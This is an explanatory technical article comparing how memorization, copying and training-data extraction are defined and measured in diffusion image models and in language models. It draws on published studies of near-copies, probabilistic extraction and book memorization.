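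Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies began to appear after about 300 steps per training image. At that rate, a model with 1,000 training images would produce good new faces between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps, and one with 10,000 training images would do so until about 3 million steps. With fewer than about 330 images, copying would begin before image quality stopped improving.

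The time before a model starts copying grows in proportion to the number of training images, even when all models have seen each of their images equally often. Bonnaire and colleagues showed this by using the whole training set at every step. Their result rules out the explanation that a model with more images starts copying later because it sees each one less often in a given number of steps.

They think this happens because neural networks learn smooth functions before abrupt ones. In the one-pixel example, with noise of 0.1, the ideal estimate jumps from 0.23 to 0.77 as the noisy pixel goes from 0.45 to 0.55. A partly trained network replaces this jump with a gentler slope, so it can output values between the two training images. For a large training set, the smoother function is close to the best denoiser for the whole distribution, while the abrupt details depend on the particular training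 images. Bonnaire and colleagues derived the same growing delay mathematically for a simplified network.

Larger networks went through both stages faster. Doubling the width roughly halved both the number of training steps before good images appeared and the number before copying began. A larger network therefore has a shorter period in which training can be stopped after good images appear and before copying begins.

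Whether a model memorizes depends on both training time and capacity. Gu and colleagues trained for the same number of passes at every dataset size, so the number of training steps grew with the number of images, just as the time before memorization does. The share of copies still fell from over 90% with 1,000 training images to a much lower level with 5,000, whereas it should have stayed about the same if time were the only factor. Bonnaire and colleagues likewise found that the final share of copies depended on the size of the training set. They expect that copying would never begin above a certain size, which depends on the model.

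Majhi and Bagchi's results show both effects. All their models in the table trained for 100,000 steps, except one that trained for 300,000.

| Training images | Steps per training image | Near-copies in 500 generations | Different images copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 483 | 96 |
| 200 | 500 | 401 | 128 |
| 500 | 200 | 103 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 24 | 21 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
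| 5,000 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

A second model with 1,000 training images and the usual number of steps produced 6 near-copies, so training three times as long at least quadrupled copying. But the model that trained longer still copied much less than the model with 500 training images, even though it had more training steps per image. The last row covers only copies of 2,000 of the 5,000 training images. Majhi and Bagchi also tightened their threshold slightly as the training set grew, but this is unlikely to explain such large differences.

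### Building new images from patches

Limited capacity and short training explain why a model fails to copy its training images, but not why it produces plausible pictures rather than blurs. The structure of the network helps to explain that.

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models*, study networks that process images through small local windows and apply the same calculation at every position. Such a network cannot compare a whole noisy image with whole training images. At best, it can compare each patch of the noisy image with patches from anywhere in the training images and form a weighted average, as the ideal denoiser does. The result can then be a new image that combines patches from different training images.

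This theory gives a formula that predicts what a network will generate from a given noise image. For small convolutional networks, the formula accounted for about 90% or more of the variation in pixel values in a typical image. It was less accurate for networks with attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image.

Bonnaire and colleagues argue that architecture cannot be the main cause of generalization, because models with the same architecture memorize small training sets and generalize from large ones. This is a good argument against architecture as the only cause. But if training stops before the network can copy its training images, the architecture still affects what it generates.

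### Between copying and generalization

Pham studied the transition by training models on 38 subsets of different sizes from each of four datasets. On CIFAR-10, copying began to fall at about 2,000 training images and levelled off at about 16,000. For handwritten digits, the numbers were 4,000 and 32,000. In Majhi and Bagchi's experiments with CIFAR-10, copying had almost stopped at 1,000 images. Their network had about a ninth as many parameters as Pham's main CIFAR-10 model and trained for a fifth as many steps, and they used a different distance measure. No single number of training images therefore prevents copying in every model.

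Besides memorized and generalized images, Pham's models produced spurious ones, which recur but match no training image. One was an aeroplane with a large wing that its closest training images lacked. Another was a shirt with one sleeve, although the training shirts had two sleeves or none. The shirt is new but also a mistake, and a network that assembles pictures from patches could easily produce it, since each part looks normal on its own.

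The example with two training values shows how such images can arise. If the noise is at least 0.3, the most probable noisy value after rescaling is 0.5, halfway between the two. With less noise, there are two peaks, near 0.2 and 0.8. The ideal denoiser follows the peaks as they separate, but a network that has learned only a smooth approximation of it may keep producing the middle value.

Pham also trained models on points from a circle, where generalization is easy to recognize because every correct output lies on the circle. With two training points, the model reproduced them. With nine, it began to favour some new points, and with 1,000 it produced points all around the circle.

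To compare the three kinds of image, Pham added increasing noise to generated images and tested whether the model would restore them. The model could generally restore memorized images after the most noise, spurious images after somewhat less, and generalized images only after very little. A few hand-picked images from Stable Diffusion suggested a similar order for how strongly the model pulls nearby noisy images toward each one. The intermediate images resembled training photographs of rooms but had different rugs or curtains. Webster would probably call these template copies, so a spurious image can be a partial copy as well as a flawed new image.

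### Why a new image does not prove generalization

To generalize, a model must avoid near-copies and also produce images that look as if they came from the same distribution as the training images, in roughly the right proportions. A model that produces random static makes no near-copies, but its images don't look as if they came from that distribution. A model that produces the same new face every time gets the proportions wrong.

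A model can also store training images without producing them in ordinary use. With their rounds of adding and removing noise, Verma and colleagues recovered training images even from CelebA and CIFAR-10 models whose ordinary output contained no copies. They also proved why this works for the ideal denoiser. If one starts from training image $i$, adds noise with variance $q$ and removes it again, the chance of ending at a different training image is at most

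$$\frac12\sum_{j\ne i}\exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{8q}\right)$$

where $d_{ij}^2$ is the sum of the squared differences between images $i$ and $j$. For 50,000 images that are all at least 0.25 apart, this chance is below one in a million even when the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Once the process reaches a stored image, it therefore tends to stay there. Ordinary generation starts from pure noise and may rarely reach it.

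A model that cannot reproduce any whole image may still have memorized parts of images. Parts are hard to define in photographs, so *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* trained diffusion models on strings of 16 symbols generated by an artificial grammar. The grammar allows about 6.4 billion strings, and the training set contained 20,000 different ones. Only about 0.2% of random strings follow the grammar's rules.

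The models first learned to produce valid strings that were not in the training set, clear evidence of generalization. Later, they began to reuse eight-symbol pieces of the training strings more often than a perfect sampler would, before the researchers could detect any complete copies. This excess reuse began with pieces built with the most common rules. The models also produced too many of these common pieces and too few rare ones.

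Shortly before a model trained on 10,000 CelebA faces began producing copies, its generated faces showed a similar shift toward common features. The researchers measured this by estimating the frequency of each face's combination of attributes, such as being bald or wearing lipstick. This is weaker evidence of partial memorization than the grammar experiment provides, because the researchers did not show that the model had copied any part of a particular photograph. But it does show that a model can depart from the original distribution without producing near-copies.

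### Comparing two models trained on separate images

Stronger evidence of generalization comes from training two models on separate sets of images. In *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2024) divided a collection of face photographs into pairs of non-overlapping training sets, with between 1 and 100,000 images in each. They trained a model on each set, then gave both models in each pair the same starting noise.

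Two models were trained on sets of face images that had no images in common. When the sets were small, each model produced faces from its own set. With 100,000 images each, the models produced nearly identical faces, which did not match any training image in either set. These faces must have come from features shared by both sets. Two ideal denoisers would never agree like this, because each would return only images from its own training set.

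The training sets must not share near-duplicates, or both models could agree because they memorized the same picture. Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed duplicates for this reason. Agreement also does not prove that the images are right. Two models with the same architecture could make the same mistake, and two models that always output plain grey would agree perfectly, so researchers also need to check image quality and the error on held-out images.

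Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute the agreement between networks to their architecture. They found that the networks remove noise by breaking an image into wave-like patterns that follow its edges and smooth regions, then weakening the patterns that are mostly noise. This method suits photographs well, so two networks can learn nearly the same solution from different examples.

When two models train on the same images, agreement between them may be a sign of memorization rather than generalization. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, a StyleGAN and a group of diffusion models memorized 244 of the same CIFAR-10 images, compared with about 10 expected by chance. Majhi and Bagchi trained two diffusion models on the same 200 images with different random seeds. The models copied 128 and 130 images, of which 109 were the same, compared with 83 expected by chance. The first overlap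 is much further above chance, but the second could not have exceeded 128. As a share of the distance from chance to the largest possible overlap, the two are similar, at about two thirds and three fifths.

### Copying and generalizing in the same model

A model can still copy some images after it has begun to generalize. During the transition, Pham's models produced both copies and new images, and Stable Diffusion can produce a new portrait of Barack Obama as well as a near-copy of the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz. The overall share of copies can hide how much copying varies between subjects. For example, if 10% of a model's pictures show shoes, half of those are copies, and everything else is new, then only 5% of the output is copied.

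In *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied when models learn and memorize different classes of image. They analysed a simplified network trained on clusters of points and compared the results with diffusion models trained on pictures of clothing. The more varied classes were usually both learned and memorized first, but having many more examples of one class than another could reverse the order.

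A single stopping time may not suit every class, because the model may already be copying images from one class by the time it has learned another well. In the simplified network, large differences in variety between classes could shorten the period in which the model generalized without memorizing, especially when the more varied class had few examples.

### Does memorizing rare images help?

So far, memorization has looked like a failure to generalize, but Feldman (2020) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that it can be necessary for generalization. The argument concerns classifiers, which assign labels to images. A training example counts as memorized if the classifier usually labels it correctly when it is in the training set but not when it is left out:

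$$\Pr[\text{correct label}\mid\text{trained with }x]-\Pr[\text{correct label}\mid\text{trained without }x]$$

Suppose there are 1,000 rare kinds of bird, each making up one in 100,000 of all bird photographs. In a training set of 100,000 photographs, about 370 of these kinds would appear exactly once. A classifier that did not fit these single examples might mislabel every future photograph of those kinds, which together make up about 0.37% of all bird photographs. The classifier has no way to distinguish useful unusual examples from mislabelled ones in advance, so the best strategy may be to fit them all.

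Feldman and Zhang (2020) found in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that removing memorized examples from the training set reduced a classifier's accuracy on new images more than removing the same number of random examples.

*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* reports that diffusion models memorize typical examples before unusual ones. Among the strings from the artificial grammar, the models copied those built with common rules earlier on average. Repeated strings cannot explain this, because every training string was different. Chance cannot explain it either, because a perfect sampler would average less than one match with a training string per 100,000 outputs, even allowing for the extra matches with common strings.

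The models trained on faces also copied faces with common attributes earlier. The one-third rule used to detect copies probably did not create this result. The rule makes a copy harder to detect when the training set contains similar images, so if typical faces have more of these, their copies would be detected later.

Verma and colleagues report that other researchers have found that isolated images are memorized first. Nicoletti and colleagues' finding that varied classes are memorized first is consistent with this. These results may be compatible with the finding about typical faces, because the studies measure rarity differently. A face can have very common attributes but still be far from other training images in pixel distance, for instance because of its background.

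The three unusual training images that Imagen reproduced do not show whether being unusual makes memorization more likely, because answering that would also require testing typical images that occurred only once.

Feldman's argument would not show that generators need to copy rare images, even if they did memorize those images first. A classifier can benefit from remembering a single label, which is far less information than a whole picture. To draw a rare bird it has seen in only one photograph, a generator must retain something from that photograph, but it could learn the bird's colours and beak shape without reproducing the photograph. In the grammar experiment, memorization initially made the models worse, with fewer of their strings following the rules and the rare rules appearing even less often.

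## How definitions for language models differ

Nasr and colleagues adapted eidetic memorization from a definition for text, and language model researchers have since developed other definitions. Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An autoregressive model uses the text so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Two tokens are either the same or different, so researchers can define a copied passage without first choosing a distance.

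### Exact strings and the documents that contain them

In the 2020 paper that introduced eidetic memorization, Carlini and colleagues call a string $s$ of $N$ tokens extractable from a language model $f_\theta$ if there is some prompt $c$ for which

$$s=\arg\max_{s':\,|s'|=N} f_\theta(s'\mid c)$$

In words, $s$ is the most probable continuation of that prompt among all strings of the same length. Nobody can check every such string when $N$ is large, so researchers usually replace the search with greedy decoding, which generates text by always picking the most probable next token.

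The string is $k$-eidetic memorized if it is extractable and at most $k$ documents in the training set $X$ contain it:

$$\left|\{x\in X:\ s\subseteq x\}\right|\le k$$

For GPT-2, the model in that study, a document is a whole web page, so a phone number that appears 30 times on one page and nowhere else has a count of 1. GPT-2 could also complete a San Francisco street address with a correct postal code, but if thousands of pages contain that code, this is memorization only at a high $k$. The researchers selected 1,800 of GPT-2's outputs as likely copies, and more than 600 of them were exact training text.

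The definition allows any prompt, which creates a loophole like the one in the image definition. Many models will follow the prompt "Repeat the following sentence", so any sentence counts as extractable. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this loophole and avoid it by using only short prompts.

### Prompting with the text that came before

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) replaced the search for a prompt with a fixed prompt. A string $s$ is extractable with $k$ tokens of context if the training data contain a $k$-token passage $p$ followed directly by $s$, and the model, when prompted with $p$, reproduces $s$ exactly under greedy decoding. For example, if a training document contains "My phone number is 555-6789", the researcher prompts the model with "My phone number is" and checks whether it outputs "555-6789".

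The letter $k$ is now the length of the prompt, not the number of documents, and this definition sets no limit on repetition. Carlini and colleagues consider the eidetic definition useful for text that a model produces unprompted, but less useful for measuring how much of a training set a model can reproduce. They had the training set, so they could test passages directly.

The researchers usually asked for the next 50 tokens. A model with 6 billion parameters completed 33% of the test passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. The researchers deliberately included many repeated passages in their sample, so these percentages do not describe the whole training set. But they show that a model can memorize text that it reproduces only when given a long prompt. An auditor with the training set can supply such a prompt, while an outsider will rarely have the 450 tokens that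 precede a secret.

Later papers call this test discoverable extraction. It makes one attempt and gives a yes or no answer, which can be misleading. Suppose a training email contains the words "The spare key is under the blue flower pot", and each word is one token. After "The spare key is under the", the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.45 and "blue" 0.4. Greedy decoding picks "mat", so the test records no extraction. But if the model gives "flower" a probability of 0.5 after "blue", and "pot" 0.9 after "flower", ordinary random sampling reproduces the true ending with probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18.

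Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore ask how many attempts a copy would take. Let $p_z$ be the probability that one attempt produces the exact ending. A passage is $(n,p)$-discoverably extractable if $n$ independent attempts produce it at least once with probability $p$ or more:

$$1-(1-p_z)^n\ge p$$

The model needs 12 attempts to have a 90% chance of generating the spare-key sentence at least once. Hayes and colleagues don't set fixed values for the number of attempts $n$ or the probability $p$, because even a small chance of extraction may matter for a credit card number but not for a stock phrase.

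In one case, Pythia 12B, an open language model, ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens in a row and second for the next one. Greedy decoding, which always picks the top-ranked token, chose the wrong token there and did not return to the memorized text. Random sampling would have produced the whole 50-token ending 16.2% of the time. Among 10,000 Enron emails in the training data, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from the smaller Pythia 2.8B, while random sampling could extract up to 9.04% with enough attempts. The choice of method can also change which model appears to have memorized more. Greedy decoding extracted more from Pythia 1B than from the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B, but repeated sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo at every number of attempts.

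### What changes for images

The table compares these definitions with the one for images.

| | Eidetic, text | Discoverable, text | Probabilistic, text | Eidetic, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model must reproduce | A string from a document | The next tokens of a passage, often 50 | The next tokens of a passage, often 50 | A whole image |
| What counts as a match | Equality | Equality | Equality, or a few edits | Distance of at most δ |
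| Prompt | Any | The true preceding text | The true preceding text | Any; captions in practice |
| Attempts | One, in effect | One | $n$, with success probability $p$ | Not specified |
| Limit on repetition | $k$ documents | None | None | $k$ near-duplicates |

With exact matching, the number of documents that contain a string does not depend on a threshold, so the reversal in the lighthouse example, where a looser threshold made a photograph stop counting as eidetic memorized, cannot happen. But the count can be too low, because exact matching leaves out a page that contains the same paragraph with one comma changed.

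The text definition also applies to parts of documents. If 10,000 web pages contain the same slogan, the slogan's count is 10,000. The image definition applies to whole images, so 10,000 different photographs with the same logo in one corner may not count as near-duplicates. Comparing whole images may also miss Webster's template copies.

A preceding passage also helps the model differently from a caption, because it is part of the document the researcher wants to recover, whereas a caption only describes the picture. The closest equivalent for an image would be a piece of the picture itself. The standard test for text is therefore closer to what Nasr and colleagues call data reconstruction, which is recovery from a partial image, than to their experiment with captions. Extraction rates for language models are thus not comparable with those for Stable Diffusion.

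### Calculating a probability instead of waiting for a copy

The deepest difference is that researchers can calculate how likely an autoregressive text model is to produce a given passage, even if it never does so while they watch. They feed the model the prompt and the true ending together, read off the probability it gives each correct token, and multiply:

$$p_z=\prod_{t=a+1}^{a+T}\Pr(z_t\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})$$

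Here the prompt has $a$ tokens and the ending has $T$. The calculation takes a single pass through the model and no random sampling.

A diffusion model provides no such list of probabilities. Its output depends on a random start and on fresh noise at many later steps, and the probability of any one exact set of pixel values is practically zero. What matters is the total probability of all the images close enough to count as copies:

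$$q=\Pr\left[\ell(x,\hat x)\le\delta\right]$$

Researchers normally estimate $q$ by generating many images and counting the near-copies. Hasegawa and Yasuda instead run generation backwards from a training image, which gives only an approximation.

Suppose a text model gives each of the 50 tokens in a correct ending a probability of 0.8. The probability of the whole ending is $0.8^{50}$, or about one in 70,000, and one pass through the model is enough to calculate it. If an image model produces a near-copy of some photograph at the same rate, it takes about 210,000 generations to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Estimating the rate to within about 20% takes around 100 near-copies, or about seven million generations.

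### Length, edits and probability as thresholds

To define memorization in language models, researchers must decide how long a passage has to be, how many changes to allow and how likely the model must be to generate it, rather than set a pixel threshold.

A passage's probability falls as it gets longer. If every token has a probability of 90%, the passage has a probability of 35% at 10 tokens, 0.5% at 50 and 0.003% at 100. A fixed cut-off is therefore much stricter for long passages. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a 50-token ending as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

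They tested overlapping passages throughout 200 books and measured how much of each book the extracted endings covered. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, endings with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of the first *Harry Potter* novel. With a cut-off of 50%, coverage fell to 43%. For another novel, *Sandman Slim*, the figures were 0.4% and 0.1%. The cut-off therefore greatly changes the figure for *Harry Potter*, but at both cut-offs the model memorized more of it than of *Sandman Slim*.

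Whatever the cut-off, a capable model can guess very short passages without having memorized them. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues about recovering copyrighted books, counts matches of just five words in a row, while the usual minimum for text is 50 tokens, or roughly 25 to 40 words. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this measurement is invalid. The prompts were detailed plot summaries, which may have supplied some of the matching words. Liu and colleagues did not run the same test on books the model had never trained on, so it is impossible to tell how many of their matches are spurious. Cooper's objections show that these figures cannot establish how much the model memorized, not that it memorized little.

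Definitions of memorization that allow edits bring text closer to images. The Hamming distance counts the positions at which two token sequences differ, and the Levenshtein distance counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. If a model adds one word near the start of a 50-token passage but otherwise reproduces it exactly, nearly every later token moves one place. The Hamming distance may then be close to 50, while the Levenshtein distance is 2, for the added word and the last token it pushed out. Hamming distance greatly exaggerates this small shift, just as pixel distance does when an image moves slightly sideways. Neither Hamming nor Levenshtein distance takes meaning into account, so one wrong digit in a phone number may count no more than a changed "the".

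Allowing edits also removes most of the computational advantage of text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about 1.25 trillion sequences differ from a 50-token passage in at most two positions, which is too many to calculate the probability of each and add them up. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that a reliable estimate by sampling can take about 100,000 generations per passage when the true probability is 0.1%.

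Their alternative is a form of beam search that keeps only the 20 or so most probable partial continuations at every token. It then adds up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are within the allowed number of edits. The sum can miss some near-copies but includes nothing else, so the true probability is at least that high. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

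For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the model had a 14.3% probability of producing the exact ending. Two slightly altered versions had probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%, so the model would produce an exact or near copy at least 35.8% of the time. In a sample of Wikipedia passages, allowing edits raised the share that counted as extractable from 1.42% to 2.57%. Requiring an exact match can therefore miss much of the copying in text, as it would in images.

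### Comparing with text the model never saw

A high probability may only mean that a passage is easy to predict. In a 2022 study, Carlini and colleagues checked this by giving the same passages to a model trained on them and to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. The first model completed 40% correctly, while GPT-2 completed about 6%, mostly number sequences and common phrases. Hayes and colleagues compared the Enron emails with 10,000 emails from a spam collection that the model had not trained on. With 500,000 attempts and a required success probability of 90%, 4.4% of the Enron emails were extractable, compared with 0.3% of the others. The gap is large, but spam and office correspondence may not be equally predictable.

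In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues turn such checks into a formal test. They apply the same procedure to passages the model trained on and to similar passages it did not train on. A training passage counts as memorized only if its score exceeds a cut-off that few of the unseen passages reach. The test uses conformal p-values, as does Majhi and Bagchi's audit of Stable Diffusion.

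The test also closes the loophole in the 2020 definition without a special rule against prompts that contain the passage. When the researchers asked a version of OLMo 2, an open language model, to repeat passages from its prompt, it succeeded with 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of the unseen ones. Because the rates are nearly the same, success at this task is not evidence of memorization.

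Their main experiment used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training data ended. Each prompt had 50 tokens. With greedy decoding, the model correctly completed the next 10 tokens of 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate, measured on the unseen passages, was 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent extractions can be attributed to predictability. This estimate covers the whole group and does not identify which matches are false. For 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only match among the unseen passages was text that the model had in fact trained on.

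Longer endings gave fewer matches but better evidence of memorization. With the false-positive rate held to about 0.1%, the test attributed 2.64% of the 50-token endings to memorization, compared with 1.06% of the 10-token ones. A 10-token ending needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, while a 50-token ending needed only about 0.000009, because the model almost never assigns even that small a probability to unseen text of that length.

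### Memorized but out of reach

To set a cut-off for a single book in Llama 3.1's training data, Cooper and colleagues compared it with a later book by the same author. They removed older quotations from the later book, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven", because the model could have memorized those elsewhere. They then used the highest probability among the remaining 50-token endings as the cut-off. Across four pairs of books, the cut-offs ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$.

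By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*. In a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, only one passage exceeded the cut-off, which the researchers treat as effectively no evidence of memorization. That is sensible, because even if the model has seen neither of two books, one of them will contain the higher-scoring passage. Chance is very unlikely to put two thirds of a book above the cut-off. But the cut-off comes from a single comparison book, so its error rate is unknown, and it relies on the author's later prose being about as predictable as the earlier prose.

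Nobody could extract most of these passages by sampling. A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would need about $3\times10^{21}$ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

Cooper and colleagues therefore propose that a passage should count as "extractable memorization" only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and a fixed procedure reproduces it with near certainty within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies if the match must be exact, or 18.7% if up to five token edits are allowed. The rest of the 68.5% counts as memorized under their test but not as extractable.

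Searches of image models have the opposite limitation. When researchers find a near-copy among 500 generations, they know that the model can produce it in practice, but they may not know how often an unmemorized image would match by chance. They also cannot detect the image equivalent of a passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$, because they can count only the copies that appear.

### Does extraction define memorization?

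The image definition of eidetic memorization includes extraction. Recent work on text mostly treats memorization as a property of the model's parameters and extraction as one way to detect it. Cooper and colleagues argue in their study of books that when a model reproduces a long and distinctive training passage that was not in the prompt, its parameters must encode that passage in some form, because the passage could not have come from anywhere else. The same reasoning applies to the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz.

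Some researchers doubt that extraction is reliable evidence of memorization, because language models can complete passages word for word even when those passages were not in their training data. In the 2026 paper on first principles, Cooper and colleagues reply that the studies behind this objection did not remove near-duplicates, so the models may well have trained on almost the same text. They add that if one procedure fails on unseen text, that does not discredit another procedure whose cut-off accounts for such failures. The second reply is stronger because it holds even if some of the passages were new to the model.

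For images, the two views sometimes give different answers. A chance match with a training photograph of a blue sky satisfies the definition, although the model may have stored nothing about that photograph. Conversely, a search of ordinary output would have missed the training images that Verma and colleagues recovered by repeatedly adding and removing noise.

The literal definition is good enough for deciding whether a model can output a private picture, since the harm does not depend on how the model came to produce it. For claims about what a model contains, it is better to treat extraction as evidence of memorization. This requires ruling out coincidence, and it allows that a model may have memorized an image that nobody has extracted.

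The distinction has reached the courts, because a model that contains a copy of a work might itself infringe copyright. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, contrast two rulings from November 2025. A court in Munich found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics that had appeared in its output, while the High Court in London found that Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of images from the photo agency Getty. The cases involved different models, works and laws, so they do not show that text and images need different rules. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find a copy inside a language model only if the work is easy to extract, though they consider that outcome unsatisfying. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the American lawsuits.

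### Image models that generate tokens

Some models fall between the two kinds of definition. Many autoregressive image models turn a picture into a sequence of tokens, predict the tokens and decode them back into pixels, so they can continue a picture from its first tokens, much as a language model continues a sentence.

The attack in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, which recovered up to 698 training images from models trained on ImageNet, relies on this. It has three steps:

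1. Give the model each complete training image as tokens, and measure how well it predicts them in a single pass. Keep the five best-predicted images in each of the 1,000 categories.
2. Give the model the first tokens of each of these 5,000 images, and let it generate the rest.
3. Decode the result, and count the image as memorized if its SSCD similarity to the original is at least 0.75.

The 698 images came from the largest model, VAR-d30, while two others, RAR-XXL and MAR-H, yielded 36 and 5. None of the generated token sequences exactly matched the original, so the count would have been zero for all three models under a text definition that requires equality. Presumably, slightly different tokens can decode into almost the same picture.

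The first step used the complete training images to choose candidates, which an outsider without the training set could not do. The low figure of 5,000 generations does not include this step. The researchers report that their method reproduced no held-out images, so the opening tokens alone are unlikely to explain the matches.

For VAR and RAR, which assign probabilities to tokens, one can calculate the probability of an exact token sequence, as for text. This leaves out other sequences that produce near-copies, since the extracted images show that a near-copy can have different tokens. The total probability of all the sequences that decode into a near-copy is as hard to calculate as the probability of a text passage with edits. For MAR, even the simpler calculation is unavailable, because it uses a small diffusion model to generate tokens with continuous values.

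### Language models that generate by diffusion

A diffusion language model starts with some or all of its tokens hidden and fills them in over several steps, often more than one at a time and not necessarily from left to right. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, adapt the probabilistic definition to such models. They hide any chosen set of tokens, not just the end of a passage, and test whether the model restores all of them exactly.

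If the model fills in the group of tokens $\Delta_i$ at step $i$, the probability of a perfect result for that order is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N}\ \prod_{j\in\Delta_i}\Pr(z_j\mid\text{tokens visible before step }i)$$

The order varies between attempts, so Luo and colleagues average this product over many random orders. In a test on 200 passages, averages over 1,024 patterns of hidden tokens agreed well with the results of 100,000 actual generations per passage. Diffusion therefore does not by itself rule out calculating probabilities. The greater obstacles for images are continuous pixel values and the need to count every picture within the threshold.

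The number of steps affects how much the model copies. Suppose a diffusion model fills in "blue flower pot" in the spare-key sentence in one step. It predicts each word without seeing the other two, and might give them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the probability of producing all three is 3.6%. If it fills them in one at a time from left to right, it can use each correct word to predict the next. With the earlier probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the probability of producing all three is 18%. Luo and colleagues proved that splitting the same order into smaller steps never lowers the probability of an exact copy, if extra correct context never makes the remaining tokens less likely.

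In their experiments, they trained several models further on the Enron emails and tested whether the models could complete email addresses from the 100 preceding tokens. The table shows how many of 3,000 addresses each model would have at least a 50% chance of reproducing within 10,000 attempts.

| Model | All tokens in one step | One token per step |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, 1.1 billion parameters | 0 | 16 |
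| Diffusion, 8 billion parameters (LLaDA) | 9 | 179 |
| Autoregressive, 1.1 billion parameters | not applicable | 213 |

The two smaller models were trained on the same data with the same amount of computation, so the difference between 16 and 213 probably comes from how they learn and generate text. Luo and colleagues suggest that hiding random tokens during training makes it harder for a diffusion model to learn long unbroken passages. But the models were tested on completing a passage from its beginning, which is what an autoregressive model is trained to do, and a test with gaps scattered through the text might narrow the difference.
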